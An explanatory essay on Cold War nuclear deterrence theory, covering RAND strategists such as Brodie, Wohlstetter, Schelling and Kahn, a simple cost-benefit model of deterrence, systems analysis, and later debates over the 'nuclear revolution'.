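# Nuclear deterrence theory, mutual assured destruction and the RAND strategists

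## What does it mean to deter an attack?

Deterrence means keeping someone from acting by making them expect that the action will do them more harm than good. The idea is much older than nuclear weapons. Lawrence Freedman, in *Introduction* (2021), traces it to criminology. Writing in the 1770s, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham supposed that criminals weigh punishment against profit, and proposed the word "determent" for the effect. Nuclear weapons made the idea central to military strategy, because two countries that both have them can do each other harm that far outweighs anything either could hope to gain. Nuclear deterrence theory is the study of how the threat of nuclear retaliation can prevent an attack, and when it fails to. Much of the theory dates from between 1946 and 1966, and much of it came from civilians who worked at or were associated with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation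 in Santa Monica, California, whose main customer was the US Air Force.

Four of these civilians matter most here. Bernard Brodie asked what armed forces are for once a war could ruin both sides. Albert Wohlstetter asked whether a country's bombers and missiles would survive a surprise attack. Thomas Schelling, an economist, asked how anyone could make a believable threat to do something suicidal. Herman Kahn asked what a country should do if deterrence failed and a nuclear war began, a question most people preferred to avoid.

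### The weapons and how they reach their targets

The atomic bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima in August 1945 exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT and killed an estimated 70,000 to 140,000 people by the end of that year. The first full-scale hydrogen bomb, which the United States tested in 1952, was about 700 times as powerful. The radius of severe blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of explosive power, so a bomb 700 times as powerful flattens about 80 times the area, enough to cover a very large city.

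Smaller hydrogen bombs would be enough for most purposes. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) estimated that five half-megaton weapons (each with the force of 500,000 tons of TNT), landing on average two miles from their aim points, would kill half the people in a city of 900,000 spread over 40 square miles if they had no shelters. With good blast shelters, killing half would take about 60 weapons, and with shelters deep in rock it might take over a thousand. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (1959), Wohlstetter and Rowen estimated that a Soviet attack in 1963 could kill 160 million people in a United States without effective defences.

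Bombers, land-based missiles and submarines can all deliver such weapons, but for deterrence they differ mainly in how easily an enemy can find and hit them first. Bombers are based at known airfields. They can take off on warning, and commanders can recall them, but they spend most of their time on the ground. Wohlstetter cites official figures showing that American bombers flew an average of 31 hours a month in 1956, about four per cent of the time. He reckoned that one Soviet missile costing perhaps $16 million might eliminate an unprotected squadron that cost half a billion dollars to run for five years, including its tankers.

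A missile at a fixed site on land is not much harder to locate, at least once satellites can photograph the ground. Wohlstetter and Rowen expected the United States to know roughly where most Soviet sites were by 1965. But a reinforced shelter forces the attacker to land a warhead close to the missile, and if the sites are far enough apart, the attacker needs a separate warhead for each. Submarines are the hardest to attack because they move and hide. According to Freedman, they are the main reason retaliation eventually became so hard to prevent. But launching a missile can reveal a submarine's position, and an enemy who cannot find the submarine may still be able to destroy the communication centres that would send it orders.

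### Kinds of deterrence and kinds of attack

A defender can discourage an attack by punishment or by denial. Deterrence by punishment is the threat to inflict unacceptable harm in return; nuclear retaliation is the extreme case and severe economic sanctions a milder one. Deterrence by denial means making the attack unlikely to achieve its aim, for instance by deploying enough troops and tanks to stop an invasion. According to Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*, most classic studies rate denial as more reliable. An attacker can count tanks but can only guess whether the defender would carry out a punishment and accept the attacker's response. Freedman recounts that when NATO considered relying on denial in Europe, critics objected that large conventional forces were expensive and that the lack of a nuclear threat might tempt the Soviet Union to test NATO's defenses.

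The credibility of a threat also depends on whose territory it protects. Direct deterrence protects a country's own territory, while extended deterrence protects an ally's. Schelling argued in *The Art of Commitment* that threats to defend the homeland are almost inherently credible, but that a government has to work to persuade others it would fight abroad even if it would suffer greatly. In Cold War debates, the question was whether an American president would "sacrifice New York for Paris". The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 leaves room for this doubt because, under Article 5, each member must take only "such action as it deems necessary" after an attack on another. Mazarr describes the wording as a compromise between European governments, which wanted a nearly automatic response, and the US Congress, which wanted to keep its war powers.

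All these threats aim to stop someone from acting. Compellence uses a threat to make someone act or undo what they have already done. Both kinds of threat also depend on a promise, since someone who expects to suffer either way has no reason to comply. Schelling pointed out in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the victim must believe that complying will avert the pain.

In nuclear strategy, a first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them, so a country could fire the first weapon of a war without attempting a first strike. A country has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a first strike and still retaliate with devastating effect. When both sides have this capability, each can destroy the other even after a first strike, which strategists came to call mutual assured destruction. The number of weapons a country owns in peacetime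 is a poor guide to whether it has a second-strike capability because, as Wohlstetter noted, one old atomic bomb from an obsolete aircraft could destroy many modern aircraft on the ground.

Counterforce targeting aims at the enemy's military forces, especially nuclear forces. Countervalue targeting, which strategists of the 1950s also called "city-busting", aims at cities and industry. Retaliation can be directed at forces as well as cities. Wohlstetter and Rowen wanted counterforce weapons for use after a Soviet attack, to destroy bombers and missiles that had not yet left. They calculated that this, together with better protection for American forces and air defences, might cut the American dead from 160 million to 60 million. Strategists call that aim damage limitation. The US government still distinguishes between counterforce and countervalue. The Department of Defense's *Report on the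 Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024), quoted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), commits the country to keeping counterforce capabilities and "does not rely on a counter-value or minimum-deterrence approach". Minimum deterrence is the view that a small force able to hit cities is enough.

A pre-emptive attack is a first strike against an enemy who seems about to strike. A preventive attack comes earlier, to stop a future shift in power that may or may not lead to war. *The War of Fog*, an editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites Israel's 1967 attack on the Arab forces drawn up against it as pre-emption and Japan's 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor as prevention. RAND's *Striking First* (2006) explains that a government considering pre-emption has to judge whether the enemy's attack is imminent and inevitable, while one considering prevention has to predict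 what the enemy will be able and willing to do years later. Faced with such uncertainty, leaders have usually preferred deterrence, as American leaders did when the Soviet Union was first developing nuclear weapons.

### The attacker's calculation

The definition of deterrence as a comparison of costs and gains turns easily into arithmetic. Let *g* be the gain that the attacker expects from the attack itself, which is the value of the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it. Let *p* be the probability that the victim retaliates, *c* the cost of that retaliation to the attacker, and *v* the value that the attacker puts on not attacking. Attacking is then worth *g* − (*p* × *c*), and the threat deters when

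*g* < (*p* × *c*) + *v*.

If the attacker regards the situation without an attack as neutral, *v* is zero, and the attack is deterred when its expected gain is less than the expected cost of retaliation. Punishment raises the expected cost through *p* and *c*, while denial reduces the expected gain by lowering *g*. All four quantities are the attacker's own estimates, so a defender with a strong arsenal and a firm intention to use it will not deter an attacker who believes the defender is weak or will not retaliate.

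*Some Thoughts on Deterrence*, a RAND paper by Alan Vick (1983), gives an example of this form. An unpunished attack is worth 10 to the attacker. Retaliation, which the attacker thinks is 80 per cent likely, would subtract 20 from that. Attacking is therefore worth 10 − (0.8 × 20) = −6. Not attacking is worth 0, so the attacker holds back. With these values, the threat works as long as the attacker thinks retaliation is more than 50 per cent likely.

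The first row of the table is Vick's case. The other rows change one number at a time, for illustration, and give three different failures.

| Situation | *g* | *p* | *c* | Value of attacking | Value of not attacking (*v*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 0.8 | 20 | −6 | 0 | No attack |
| Most of the retaliatory force does not survive | 10 | 0.8 | 5 | +6 | 0 | Attack |
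| The attacker doubts the threat | 10 | 0.3 | 20 | +4 | 0 | Attack |
| Peace looks worse than war | 10 | 0.8 | 20 | −6 | −8 | Attack |

Vick warns that the numbers are arbitrary, that nobody can achieve the precision they imply, and that there is little evidence of leaders reasoning this way. The inequality is still useful for sorting disagreements about deterrence by the term they concern.

### How deterrence fails

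In the second row of the table, the victim is as willing to retaliate as before, but a first strike has destroyed most of the means. The cost of retaliation drops from 20 to 5, and the attack becomes worth making. Wohlstetter worried about this case, and it explains why the strategists spent so much time on the survival of bombers, missiles and submarines. The cost also depends on how much a government will tolerate, not only on how many weapons get through. Vick gives the example of North Vietnam, which fought on after taking several times as many casualties as the American forces, contrary to what an American calculation would have predicted.

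In the third row, the weapons survive but the attacker doubts that anyone will use them. One response is for the defender to strengthen local defences. If that cut the attacker's expected gain from 10 to 4, attacking would be worth 4 − (0.3 × 20) = −2, even though the nuclear threat is no more believable than before. This is the case for putting troops on an ally's soil instead of relying on a nuclear promise alone.

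A defender can instead make retaliation more terrible. Vick calculates that if the attacker stands to gain 20 and sees only a one-in-ten chance of retaliation, retaliation has to leave the attacker at −180 for the expected value of attacking to fall to zero. The same arithmetic suggests that if the loss were infinite, any chance of retaliation above zero would deter an attack, and a small force aimed at cities would be enough.

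Vick rejects that conclusion. His counterexample is an air traveller who regards death as an infinite loss, knows that aeroplanes sometimes crash, and flies from Los Angeles to New York anyway. He infers that people treat very small probabilities as zero, and he cites psychological experiments in support. The example alone does not prove this, because someone who flies may instead put a large but finite value on staying alive and weigh the small risk correctly. Either way, a defender cannot make up for a threat that nobody believes just by making it more destructive.

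In the last row, retaliation is as likely and as costly as in the starting case, and attacking is still worth −6, but doing nothing now looks worse. "Deterrence is a matter of comparative risks," Wohlstetter wrote. He suggested that Soviet leaders might fear waiting if they faced a disastrous defeat in a war on their periphery, a revolt spreading through Eastern Europe and perhaps into Russia, or the prospect of an American attack. Wohlstetter and Rowen gave figures for the last case. The near-certainty of losing ten million people to retaliation might deter Soviet leaders in a quiet year, but perhaps not if they thought the United States was very likely to strike first and kill as many as 150 million.

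Fear of attack can easily produce the −8 in the table. Suppose that peace is worth 0 to a government and suffering a first strike is worth −80. If the government sees a one in ten chance that the enemy is about to strike, waiting is worth −8. An attack worth −6 is then the better choice, if it would prevent the enemy's strike. Freedman and Mazarr both distinguish general deterrence, the ongoing effort to discourage attack in ordinary times, from immediate deterrence, the effort to stop a particular attack that seems close. Mazarr reports that most classic studies find immediate deterrence harder, partly because an aggressor in a crisis may feel too committed to back down.

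The other side faces the same calculation, so the inequality has to hold for both governments. According to Vick, each must believe that the other would retaliate and that the other is not planning to attack. Measures that strengthen the first belief can weaken the second. Vick's example is an American strategy for destroying the Soviet government, which might unnerve Soviet leaders so much that they would choose to attack.

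## Who were the RAND strategists and how did they work?

Military officers had no special experience with nuclear deterrence, because nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Civilian scientists had also just shown that they could improve on officers' judgment even in conventional fighting.

In his American Heritage essay *Scientists At War* (1983), Fred Kaplan describes an early case. In 1941 the physicist Patrick Blackett joined Britain's Coastal Command, whose aircraft were attacking German submarines with little success. The crews set their depth charges to explode at 100 feet, assuming that a submarine would see the aircraft two minutes ahead and dive that far. This was true on average, but a pilot could no longer tell where a submarine at that depth was and would probably miss it. The submarines worth attacking had noticed the aircraft late and were about 25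 feet down. Blackett's group recommended setting the charges for 25 feet, and the results were so good that captured German crews thought the British had a new explosive.

General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, feared that such scientists would return to better-paid jobs after the war. In October 1945 he pledged $10 million of unspent research money to a civilian group at the Douglas Aircraft Company. Project RAND (for "research and development") began work under contract in 1946, and its first report was a design for a satellite, according to RAND's *Our History*. Arnold had worried about the conflicts of interest in basing advisers at a manufacturer. RAND became a separate non-profit corporation on 14 May 1948, as INFORMS's *RAND Corporation* records. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND* reports that the Ford Foundation lent it money and guaranteed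 a bank loan, which gave it $1 million in operating capital. But most of its income still came from the Air Force, as Chalmers Johnson notes in *A Litany of Horrors*.

The Air Force gave RAND's analysts unusual freedom. RAND's *Project AIR FORCE* (1996) describes founding principles that gave them ready access to senior officers and let them largely choose their own subjects.

At first those subjects were mostly engineering. Early in 1947 a RAND mathematician, Olaf Helmer, suggested that military problems also needed economists and political scientists. John Williams, who ran the mathematics division, took up the idea, partly because he wanted to apply game theory to war and needed people who could estimate what different countries valued. Kaplan reports that many of RAND's engineers thought social science was unscientific, but Williams got his two new divisions, one for economics and one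 for social science.

A secret study that began in December 1951 is one example of how specialists from different fields worked together. The physicist Ernst Plesset drew circles showing how far the blast and heat of a hydrogen bomb would reach. The economist Charles Hitch, the missile specialist Jim Lipp and Bernard Brodie laid the circles over maps. They found that 55 bombs of 20 megatons each would wipe out the 50 largest Soviet cities and kill 35 million people. Lipp was working out what the bombs would do to Western Europe, but he gave up after three weeks.

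### The strategists

Andrew Marshall, one of the group, later estimated that RAND never had more than about 25 real strategists. Nine of them appear repeatedly in the history of deterrence theory.

| Strategist | Training | Work with RAND | Other roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernard Brodie (1910–1978) | Political science | On the staff 1951–1966 | Edited *The Absolute Weapon* (1946); advised the Air Force chief of staff on targets, 1950–1951 |
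| Albert Wohlstetter (1913–1997) | Mathematical logic | Led the bomber-basing studies from 1951 | Taught at the University of Chicago |
| Herman Kahn (1922–1983) | Physics | On the staff from the late 1940s to 1961 | Co-founded the Hudson Institute, a rival research centre, in 1961 |
| Thomas Schelling (1921–2016) | Economics | Visiting consultant from summer 1957 | Taught at Yale and Harvard; Nobel prize in economics, 2005 |
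| William Kaufmann (1918–2008) | Political science | On the staff from 1956 | Pentagon consultant from 1961 |
| Andrew Marshall (1921–2019) | Economics and statistics | On the staff from 1949 | Directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, 1973–2015 |
| Henry Rowen (1925–2015) | Engineering and economics | Worked on the basing studies from the early 1950s | Pentagon official from 1961; president of RAND, 1967–1972 |
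| Alain Enthoven (born 1930) | Economics | On the staff 1956–1960 | Headed systems analysis at the Pentagon in the 1960s |
| Daniel Ellsberg (1931–2023) | Economics | On the staff from 1959 | Pentagon adviser; leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971 |

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian in the social science division and Albert's wife, also belongs among the RAND strategists. Her *Pearl Harbor* (1962) found that American intelligence had plenty of evidence of the coming Japanese attack, but that a mass of irrelevant and misleading signals hid it. Rowen, in a commentary in Zarate and Sokolski's *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009), says that she helped Albert understand how organisations behave, and that no outsider can know how much of his work he owed to her.

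### Systems analysis

RAND's main method, systems analysis, grew out of the wartime work, which Americans called operations research. Blackett's group took the aircraft, the depth charges and the aim of sinking submarines as given, and could check its ideas against records of recent attacks. Systems analysts studied forces that would not exist for years, and could change the equipment as well as the tactics. They also had to ask what the forces were for, and they had no records of nuclear war to consult.

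Wohlstetter described the method in a 1968 essay that Zarate and Sokolski reprint. An analyst begins with an objective but treats it as provisional, since the client may have asked the wrong question. When the Air Force asked where to put overseas bomber bases, his team decided that the more important question was whether the bombers would survive a Soviet attack.

The next step is to compare whole systems at equal cost. Suppose a government can afford either 100 missiles in the open or 60 in reinforced underground silos. The cost of each option must include the crews, warning radars and communications that the missiles need over their working lives. Otherwise, a missile that is cheap to build but relies on an expensive warning network will seem cheaper than it is.

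Then the analyst lets the enemy choose its best reply. Say the enemy has 100 warheads, each with a 90 per cent chance of destroying a missile in the open and a 30 per cent chance of destroying one in a silo. If it aims one warhead at each missile in the open, about 10 survive. Against the silos it can aim two warheads at 40 of them and one at each of the other 20, which leaves

(40 × 0.7²) + (20 × 0.7) = 33.6,

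or about 34 missiles. The force that looked smaller in peacetime is more than three times as large after an attack.

The enemy might do better still by attacking the headquarters that would order the missiles to fire instead of the missiles themselves, so the comparison has to cover the whole system. Rowen recalls that Wohlstetter asked a RAND engineer, Paul Baran, what would happen if an attack destroyed the main switching centres of the telephone company AT&T. Baran answered that the national communications system would collapse. His remedy, published in 1964, was to split messages into blocks that could travel by whatever routes survived. This idea later contributed to the internet.

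Finally, the analyst tests the result against uncertainty. Nobody knows how accurate the enemy's future missiles will be, so the 30 per cent is a guess. Wohlstetter handled this by making assumptions that favoured the option he expected to lose. If a warhead's chance of destroying a silo doubles to 60 per cent, about 14 of the missiles in silos survive, still more than the 10 in the open. The silos lose their advantage only when the chance passes about 69 per cent. An analyst who is confident that it will stay below that can recommend silos without knowing the exact figure.

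Wohlstetter thought that analysts could usefully look only about ten or fifteen years ahead, which limited how long any recommendation stayed useful. His example was the B-36 bomber, which its designers conceived around 1940 to drop ordinary explosives on Germany if Britain fell, but which ended up carrying nuclear bombs meant for the Soviet Union. He also thought the method worked best where a few measurable quantities, such as accuracy and explosive power, decided the outcome. He knew of no convincing analysis of a war between large armies, where terrain, training and morale matter so much.

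The procedure also didn't guarantee that analysts would think of the enemy's best reply. In a 1968 letter to the historian Michael Howard, Wohlstetter recalled that RAND's early studies of offence had matched American bombers against Soviet defences, while its studies of defence had matched Soviet bombers against American ones. He thought some of this work was excellent, but recalled that none of it examined a Soviet attack designed to destroy the American bombers on the ground.

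### Did game theory produce nuclear strategy?

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The mathematician John von Neumann, one of its founders, became a RAND consultant in December 1947. The best-known example in game theory, the prisoner's dilemma, fits an arms race. Two countries would both be better off if neither built more weapons, but each does better by building more, no matter what the other does, so both build. Kaplan calls game theory the perfect intellectual rationale for the Cold War, and Freedman has written that until the mid-1960s no serious strategist could do without its tables of pay-offs.

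The game theorist Barry O'Neill calls this a myth in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (1990). He counts something as a game model only if it states its assumptions precisely and derives the best strategy for each side. By that standard, he finds game models in only two publications in the classic literature on nuclear strategy. One is Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), whose models he calls elementary. RAND did use game theory, but for tactical problems.

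Much of what people take for game theory is decision theory, which is centuries older. Vick's calculation is an example, because its 80 per cent chance of retaliation is an assumption. A game model would derive that figure from the defender's incentives, which is the purpose of game theory. O'Neill shows that Ellsberg's well-known analysis of deterrence also assumed the opponent's probabilities. He adds that a survey found only two mathematicians among 177 strategists outside government.

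The strategists mostly agreed with him. Wohlstetter wrote that analyses like his own made little or no use of game theory, and Rowen wrote that game theory supplied "metaphors—not useful models of interactions". Schelling fits this account least easily, since he won his Nobel prize for game-theoretic work. But Benjamin Wilson, in *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (2019), quotes him as saying that the prize committee had most emphasised two publications he wrote before he knew any game theory. Martin Shubik, a pioneer of the field, reviewed *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1961 and found little evidence of game theory's formal methods in it.

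Wilson traces Schelling's idea of stable deterrence to his training in the 1940s, when he built models of how national income settles after a shock. In a 1958 paper, Schelling used the same mathematics to ask whether two countries' fears of surprise attack would die away or reinforce each other. Wilson acknowledges that the paper began with a game model but argues that the idea of stability did not come from it.

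Several scholars still give game theory a large role. Zagare (2017), in *Explaining the Long Peace*, writes that game models "found wide currency among strategic analysts". S. M. Amadae, like Paul Erickson and his co-authors, focuses more on the picture of rationality that came with the theory, in which a rational person follows fixed rules to get the most for himself. Amadae argues that anyone who accepts this as a complete account of reason will find preparing to prevail in a nuclear war more logical than settling for mutual deterrence.

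O'Neill's evidence does not refute that argument, because people can absorb a view of rationality without solving a game. But such an influence is much harder to demonstrate, and nobody needs game theory to believe that an enemy will look after its own interests. If strategists had derived their doctrines from game models, their reports should contain those models, but almost none appear. Game theory's clearest effect at RAND was on hiring, since Williams's enthusiasm for it helped bring in the economists and social scientists.

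### Did the strategists shape policy?

When Robert McNamara became secretary of defense in 1961, he put Hitch in charge of the Pentagon's budget and Enthoven in charge of systems analysis. Rowen took a post in international security, and Ellsberg advised from RAND. Kaufmann became a consultant. He drafted speeches and policy papers for seven defense secretaries and called himself a "ghost-writer" (Li, 2016). Kaplan concludes that McNamara adopted the RAND group's ideas completely for the first few years.

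The historian Bruce Kuklick argues in *Blind Oracles* that strategists' ideas mostly gave officials a way to justify what they had already chosen to do.

One of Kaplan's examples fits Kuklick's view better than his own. Kaplan credits RAND's 1952 briefings on the hydrogen bomb with building support for the weapon, and says they won over Secretary of State Dean Acheson. But President Truman had ordered work on the bomb in January 1950, on the advice of a committee that included Acheson. The briefings came too late to explain that decision, though they may have helped the campaign for a second weapons laboratory.

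The basing studies are better evidence of RAND's influence. Many in the Air Force disliked the conclusion, so it can hardly have just justified what they already wanted, yet by the end of 1955 the service had accepted it and begun to act on it. This account comes from Rowen, who co-wrote the studies, but RAND's 1996 volume also describes strong opposition within the Air Force.

The more abstract idea of stable deterrence had a different history. Wilson finds that Wohlstetter and others attached it to proposals they had worked out years earlier. That looks like the pattern Kuklick describes, except that the proposals were the strategists' own.

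The strategists seem to have had the most influence over how the United States based and protected its nuclear weapons, where they had detailed data and a client who could act on their findings. They had much less influence over decisions about whether to use those weapons. Kaplan writes that whenever policymakers considered applying the theories in a real crisis, they drew back because the uncertainties and the risk of annihilation were too great.

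## Did the atomic bomb make victory pointless?

Many people who thought about the atomic bomb in 1945 expected it to favour the aggressor. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed it, called it a weapon of aggression, surprise and terror. Bernard Brodie, then at Yale, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. He published his argument that autumn and expanded it into two chapters of *The Absolute Weapon* (1946).

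### Brodie's argument

His first premise was that one to ten bombs of the 1945 type could destroy any city in the world. Ten like the one dropped on Nagasaki would end New York's usefulness to the American economy. Distance gave little protection, because an atomic bomb would do enough damage to justify losing the bomber, which could therefore fly one way.

The second premise was that no defence would be good enough. On 28 August 1944, Britain's best day against German V-1 flying bombs, the defenders shot down 97 of the 101 that approached. The other four reached London and would have caused a disaster if they had carried atomic warheads. In his chapter *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) expected that a country could shoot down nine of every ten attacking planes and still lose its cities. If 1,000 planes attacked with one bomb each, 100 bombs would get through, and the United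 States had only 92 cities with 100,000 people or more.

The third premise was that having more bombs than the enemy stops mattering past a certain point. If 2,000 bombs are enough to destroy either side's economy, a side with 6,000 has little advantage over a side with 2,000. A larger navy can sink a smaller one, but bombs aimed at cities don't stop the enemy's bombs.

So far this supports Oppenheimer, but Brodie pointed out that the bomb favours an aggressor only if the aggressor does not fear retaliation. An aggressor who fears it must expect, even after winning, more physical destruction than any defeated nation had ever suffered, and no victory would be worth that. Retaliation need not be certain to deter an attacker, as long as the attacker believes there is a good chance of it. The main job of the military had been to win wars, Brodie wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must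 be to avert them."

Brodie's conclusion depended on the threat of retaliation. He thought a country that could use the bomb without suffering retaliation would be more inclined to attack, so the first step in any American programme was to protect the forces that would retaliate. He also worried that fear of the bomb would help a blackmailer. Hitler had made several gains without fighting because other governments dreaded war, and a future Hitler might do the same until war became unavoidable.

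Besides the retaliatory force, Brodie wanted a small professional force to invade the enemy's country and a large citizen army to resist invasion, both supplied from stockpiles because the factories would be gone. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that the military could have almost no useful purpose except averting war, since there is little reason to prepare an invasion unless there is still something to win.

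A Hoover Institution essay objects that the book based a permanent doctrine on the destruction of two flimsily built cities that had taken no precautions. It adds that a 20-kiloton bomb may do little damage to a hardened target. Hydrogen bombs soon greatly weakened this objection for cities. The objection is stronger for weapons in shelters, but if those weapons can survive an attack, retaliation becomes more likely, which supports Brodie's argument.

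### Borden's duel between nuclear forces

William Borden, a law student who had flown bombers in the war, published a rival view in November 1946 in *There Will Be No Time*. According to Kirkus Reviews (1946), he mainly argued that cities and industries had become obsolete in atomic war, and that victory would depend on eliminating the opponent's forces and stockpiles. He wanted dispersed naval forces, and extensive espionage to offset the value of surprise.

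Brodie's own premises can lead to this view. He agreed that an atomic war would be fought with the weapons already in store. If factories therefore cannot affect the outcome, bombs dropped on them would be better used against the enemy's bombs. Each side would then target the other's nuclear forces, and the number of bombs each side had would matter again.

A side with 6,000 bombs facing an enemy with 2,000 has no use for its extra 4,000 in a war on cities, but in a duel it can use them against the enemy's bases. If it destroys 90 per cent of the enemy's bombs and its air defences stop nine in ten of the remaining 200, twenty get through. Twenty bombs of the 1945 type would have been a catastrophe for the United States, but they probably would not have ended it as an industrial country.

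Brodie doubted that such an attack would work. The Allies had dropped thousands of tons of bombs on the launching sites of Germany's V-weapons, and he inferred that only occupying the sites would reliably stop the launches. He concluded that an aggressor probably could not count on eliminating all of the enemy's means of retaliation in one attack. But Borden's strategy requires only that few enough remain for the winner to survive, and that number depends on the size of the bombs.

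### What the hydrogen bomb changed

The summary report of RAND's hydrogen-bomb study, which Brodie had worked on, appeared in July 1952. It estimated that the Soviet Union could halt American industrial mobilisation for years by dropping 50 such bombs, even with little skill in choosing or hitting targets. At worst, the United States would be unable to carry on the war. The twenty bombs that got through in the example above might now be close to fatal, so a disarming attack would have to be nearly perfect.

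The report called the large-scale use of these weapons against cities national suicide for both sides, and suggested that "total victory might become an obsolete concept." If deterrence failed, the main problem might be keeping control of events, which could mean limiting both the weapons used and the aims of the war. The report still urged the United States to develop hydrogen bombs as fast as possible, though it conceded that the United States would be relatively worse off once both countries had them, because it could already do enough damage to the Soviet Union with atomic bombs.

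By 1957 Brodie had abandoned much of his earlier view that older forms of warfare would survive. In *Implications of Nuclear Weapons in Total War*, Brodie (1957) argued that atomic bombs had still left room for a real struggle for control of the air, for careful choice of industrial targets, and for armies and navies, but that hydrogen bombs did not. The 54 largest American metropolitan areas held over 60 per cent of the country's industrial capital, and there was no point in debating which factory to hit in a city that one bomb would destroy.

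Brodie was scathing about "broken-backed war", a phrase from a British government paper of 1954 for the fighting that would continue after an indecisive nuclear exchange. Armies overseas would depend on ports that would be among the first targets, and nobody seemed to know how to plan for such a war. The invasion force he had himself proposed in 1946 was meant for something similar. He wrote that strategic bombing would be decisive, but only in the sense that it would make other military operations impossible or superfluous, without giving either side a clear victory.

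He still thought the enemy's bombers should be attacked first, and in that respect he had moved towards Borden, but he regarded this as a defensive measure. An attacker could rarely be confident of destroying all the bombers, and would probably feel obliged to start attacking cities before knowing how the attack on the airfields had gone. Many airfields were near cities anyway. Talk of aiming at forces instead of people was therefore meaningless unless the attacker deliberately tried to spare cities.

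Brodie's *Strategy in the Missile Age* (1959) discussed these questions as part of a general account of strategy that covered civil defence, limited war and pre-emptive attack. He held that deterrence had to come first but might fail. He also held that some outcomes of a nuclear war would be much worse than others, which is a reason to limit the damage even if nobody can win.

### The nuclear revolution

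Later political scientists, most famously Robert Jervis and Kenneth Waltz, turned Brodie's advice to the United States into a theory of how all nuclear powers behave. H-Diplo's *Roundtable 16-33* (2025) lists Jervis's *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* and a 1990 article by Waltz among the theory's seminal works.

*Just Like Yesterday* (2023), Paul Avey's review of four books that attack the theory, explains the reasoning behind it. When both sides have a secure second-strike capability, neither can win a nuclear war. This stalemate lasts because it is almost impossible for either side to regain an advantage. Since superior forces can no longer settle a dispute, the outcome depends on which side cares more. That is usually the side defending what it already has, so a challenger should expect to fail.

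If the bomb made victory pointless, we would expect countries to stop racing to build arms and seeking superiority, because extra weapons would not bring victory. We would also expect grave crises to be rare, allies and strategic territory to matter less, and major war between nuclear powers to be very unlikely. Waltz went further than most and welcomed a gradual spread of nuclear weapons, because he thought new owners would face the same constraints as the old ones.

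The prediction about war has been the most accurate. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and Avey notes that even the theory's critics concede that nuclear weapons make major war between the states that have them less likely.

Whether the record of crises supports the theory depends on when the stalemate began. The Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 were as grave as any in the Cold War, but the Soviet Union then had few weapons that could reach the United States and could not be sure that many would survive a first strike. Soviet forces became much larger and better protected in the late 1960s. The superpowers still had dangerous moments after that, including an American nuclear alert during the Middle East war of 1973, but none as grave as the Cuban missile crisis. This pattern fits the theory, but there are too few cases for it to be strong evidence.

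The predictions about arms racing and superiority failed. The United States built 1,054 land-based missiles and 41 submarines with 16 missiles each, and had more than 400 long-range B-52 bombers. Brodie wrote in *The Development of Nuclear Strategy* (1978) that these numbers were not a response to Soviet figures. Missiles with several separately aimed warheads followed, and by then the typical error of an American land-based missile was well under 300 yards. Such accuracy is unnecessary for destroying a city but useful against missiles in silos, which should have lost their importance as targets if a first strike could achieve nothing.

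The United States also kept its alliances and continued to compete for influence abroad. War on the Rocks' *Was There a Nuclear Revolution* points out that if the nuclear revolution had governed American grand strategy, the country should have settled for a small arsenal meant only for deterrence.

### Why did the superpowers keep competing?

In *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984), Jervis argued that officials were applying the habits of conventional war, in which more and better forces bring an advantage, to nuclear weapons, for which this was no longer true. Other defenders of the theory blamed the armed services and their suppliers for pushing programmes that served their own interests.

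Leaders do make mistakes, so this could be right. But it turns the theory into an account of how governments ought to behave, and any amount of arms racing can then be explained as a mistake. To explain the race, Jervis's side needs evidence from the decisions themselves that leaders held the mistaken belief or that the armed services pressured them.

Brendan Green looked for that evidence in thousands of declassified American documents from 1969 to 1979, covering the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations. Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) discuss his book, *The Revolution that Failed*, in *Roundtable XXIII-11*. Green found little sign that the military had blocked arms control or forced counterforce weapons on civilians. Civilian leaders repeatedly drove these decisions themselves. They used treaties to cap the number of weapons, because the United States was poorly placed to compete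 on numbers, and competed on quality, where American technology was ahead. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told his British counterpart that one attraction of cruise missiles was that they made arms agreements harder to verify.

Green argues that this competition was rational because an advantage could strengthen deterrence, help in a crisis, reassure allies and strain the Soviet economy. Green and Austin Long have also argued that American counterforce worked better than outsiders knew, because American intelligence was good at finding Soviet submarines and mobile missiles, and that Soviet leaders worried about it. The Soviet arsenal was also more exposed than the American one. By Brodie's figures, land-based missiles carried about two-thirds of Soviet strategic warheads in 1978, but only 23 per cent of American ones.

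Lieber and Press (2021) argue in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* that stalemate is hard to reach and can be reversed. They think a country needs an arsenal that no conceivable first strike could destroy. A smaller one may deter attack in peacetime, but if war breaks out, the enemy has a reason to destroy it and a chance of succeeding. They cite the small Soviet arsenal of the 1950s, which made an American attack less likely but would have greatly increased the damage to the Soviet Union in a war. They also expect better sensors, accuracy and data processing to make hidden weapons easier to find.

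*The myth of the nuclear revolution* (2021), a review of Lieber and Press's book of the same title, replies that nuclear weapons differ from all others because they can end civilisation and expose both sides to a shared risk of destruction. Lieber and Press could accept this and still hold that governments will compete to reduce their own risk.

Charles Glaser's objections to Green are more specific. In the roundtable, he doubts that the Cold War balance was as delicate as Green says, or that an advantage is possible once both sides have large forces. He also thinks Green underestimates the military's influence. Talmadge and colleagues report Green's reply that Glaser demands much stronger evidence from him than the theory's supporters ever produced for their own account of the military. That is a fair point about the origins of the arms race, but it does not show that winning the race would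 have brought any benefit.

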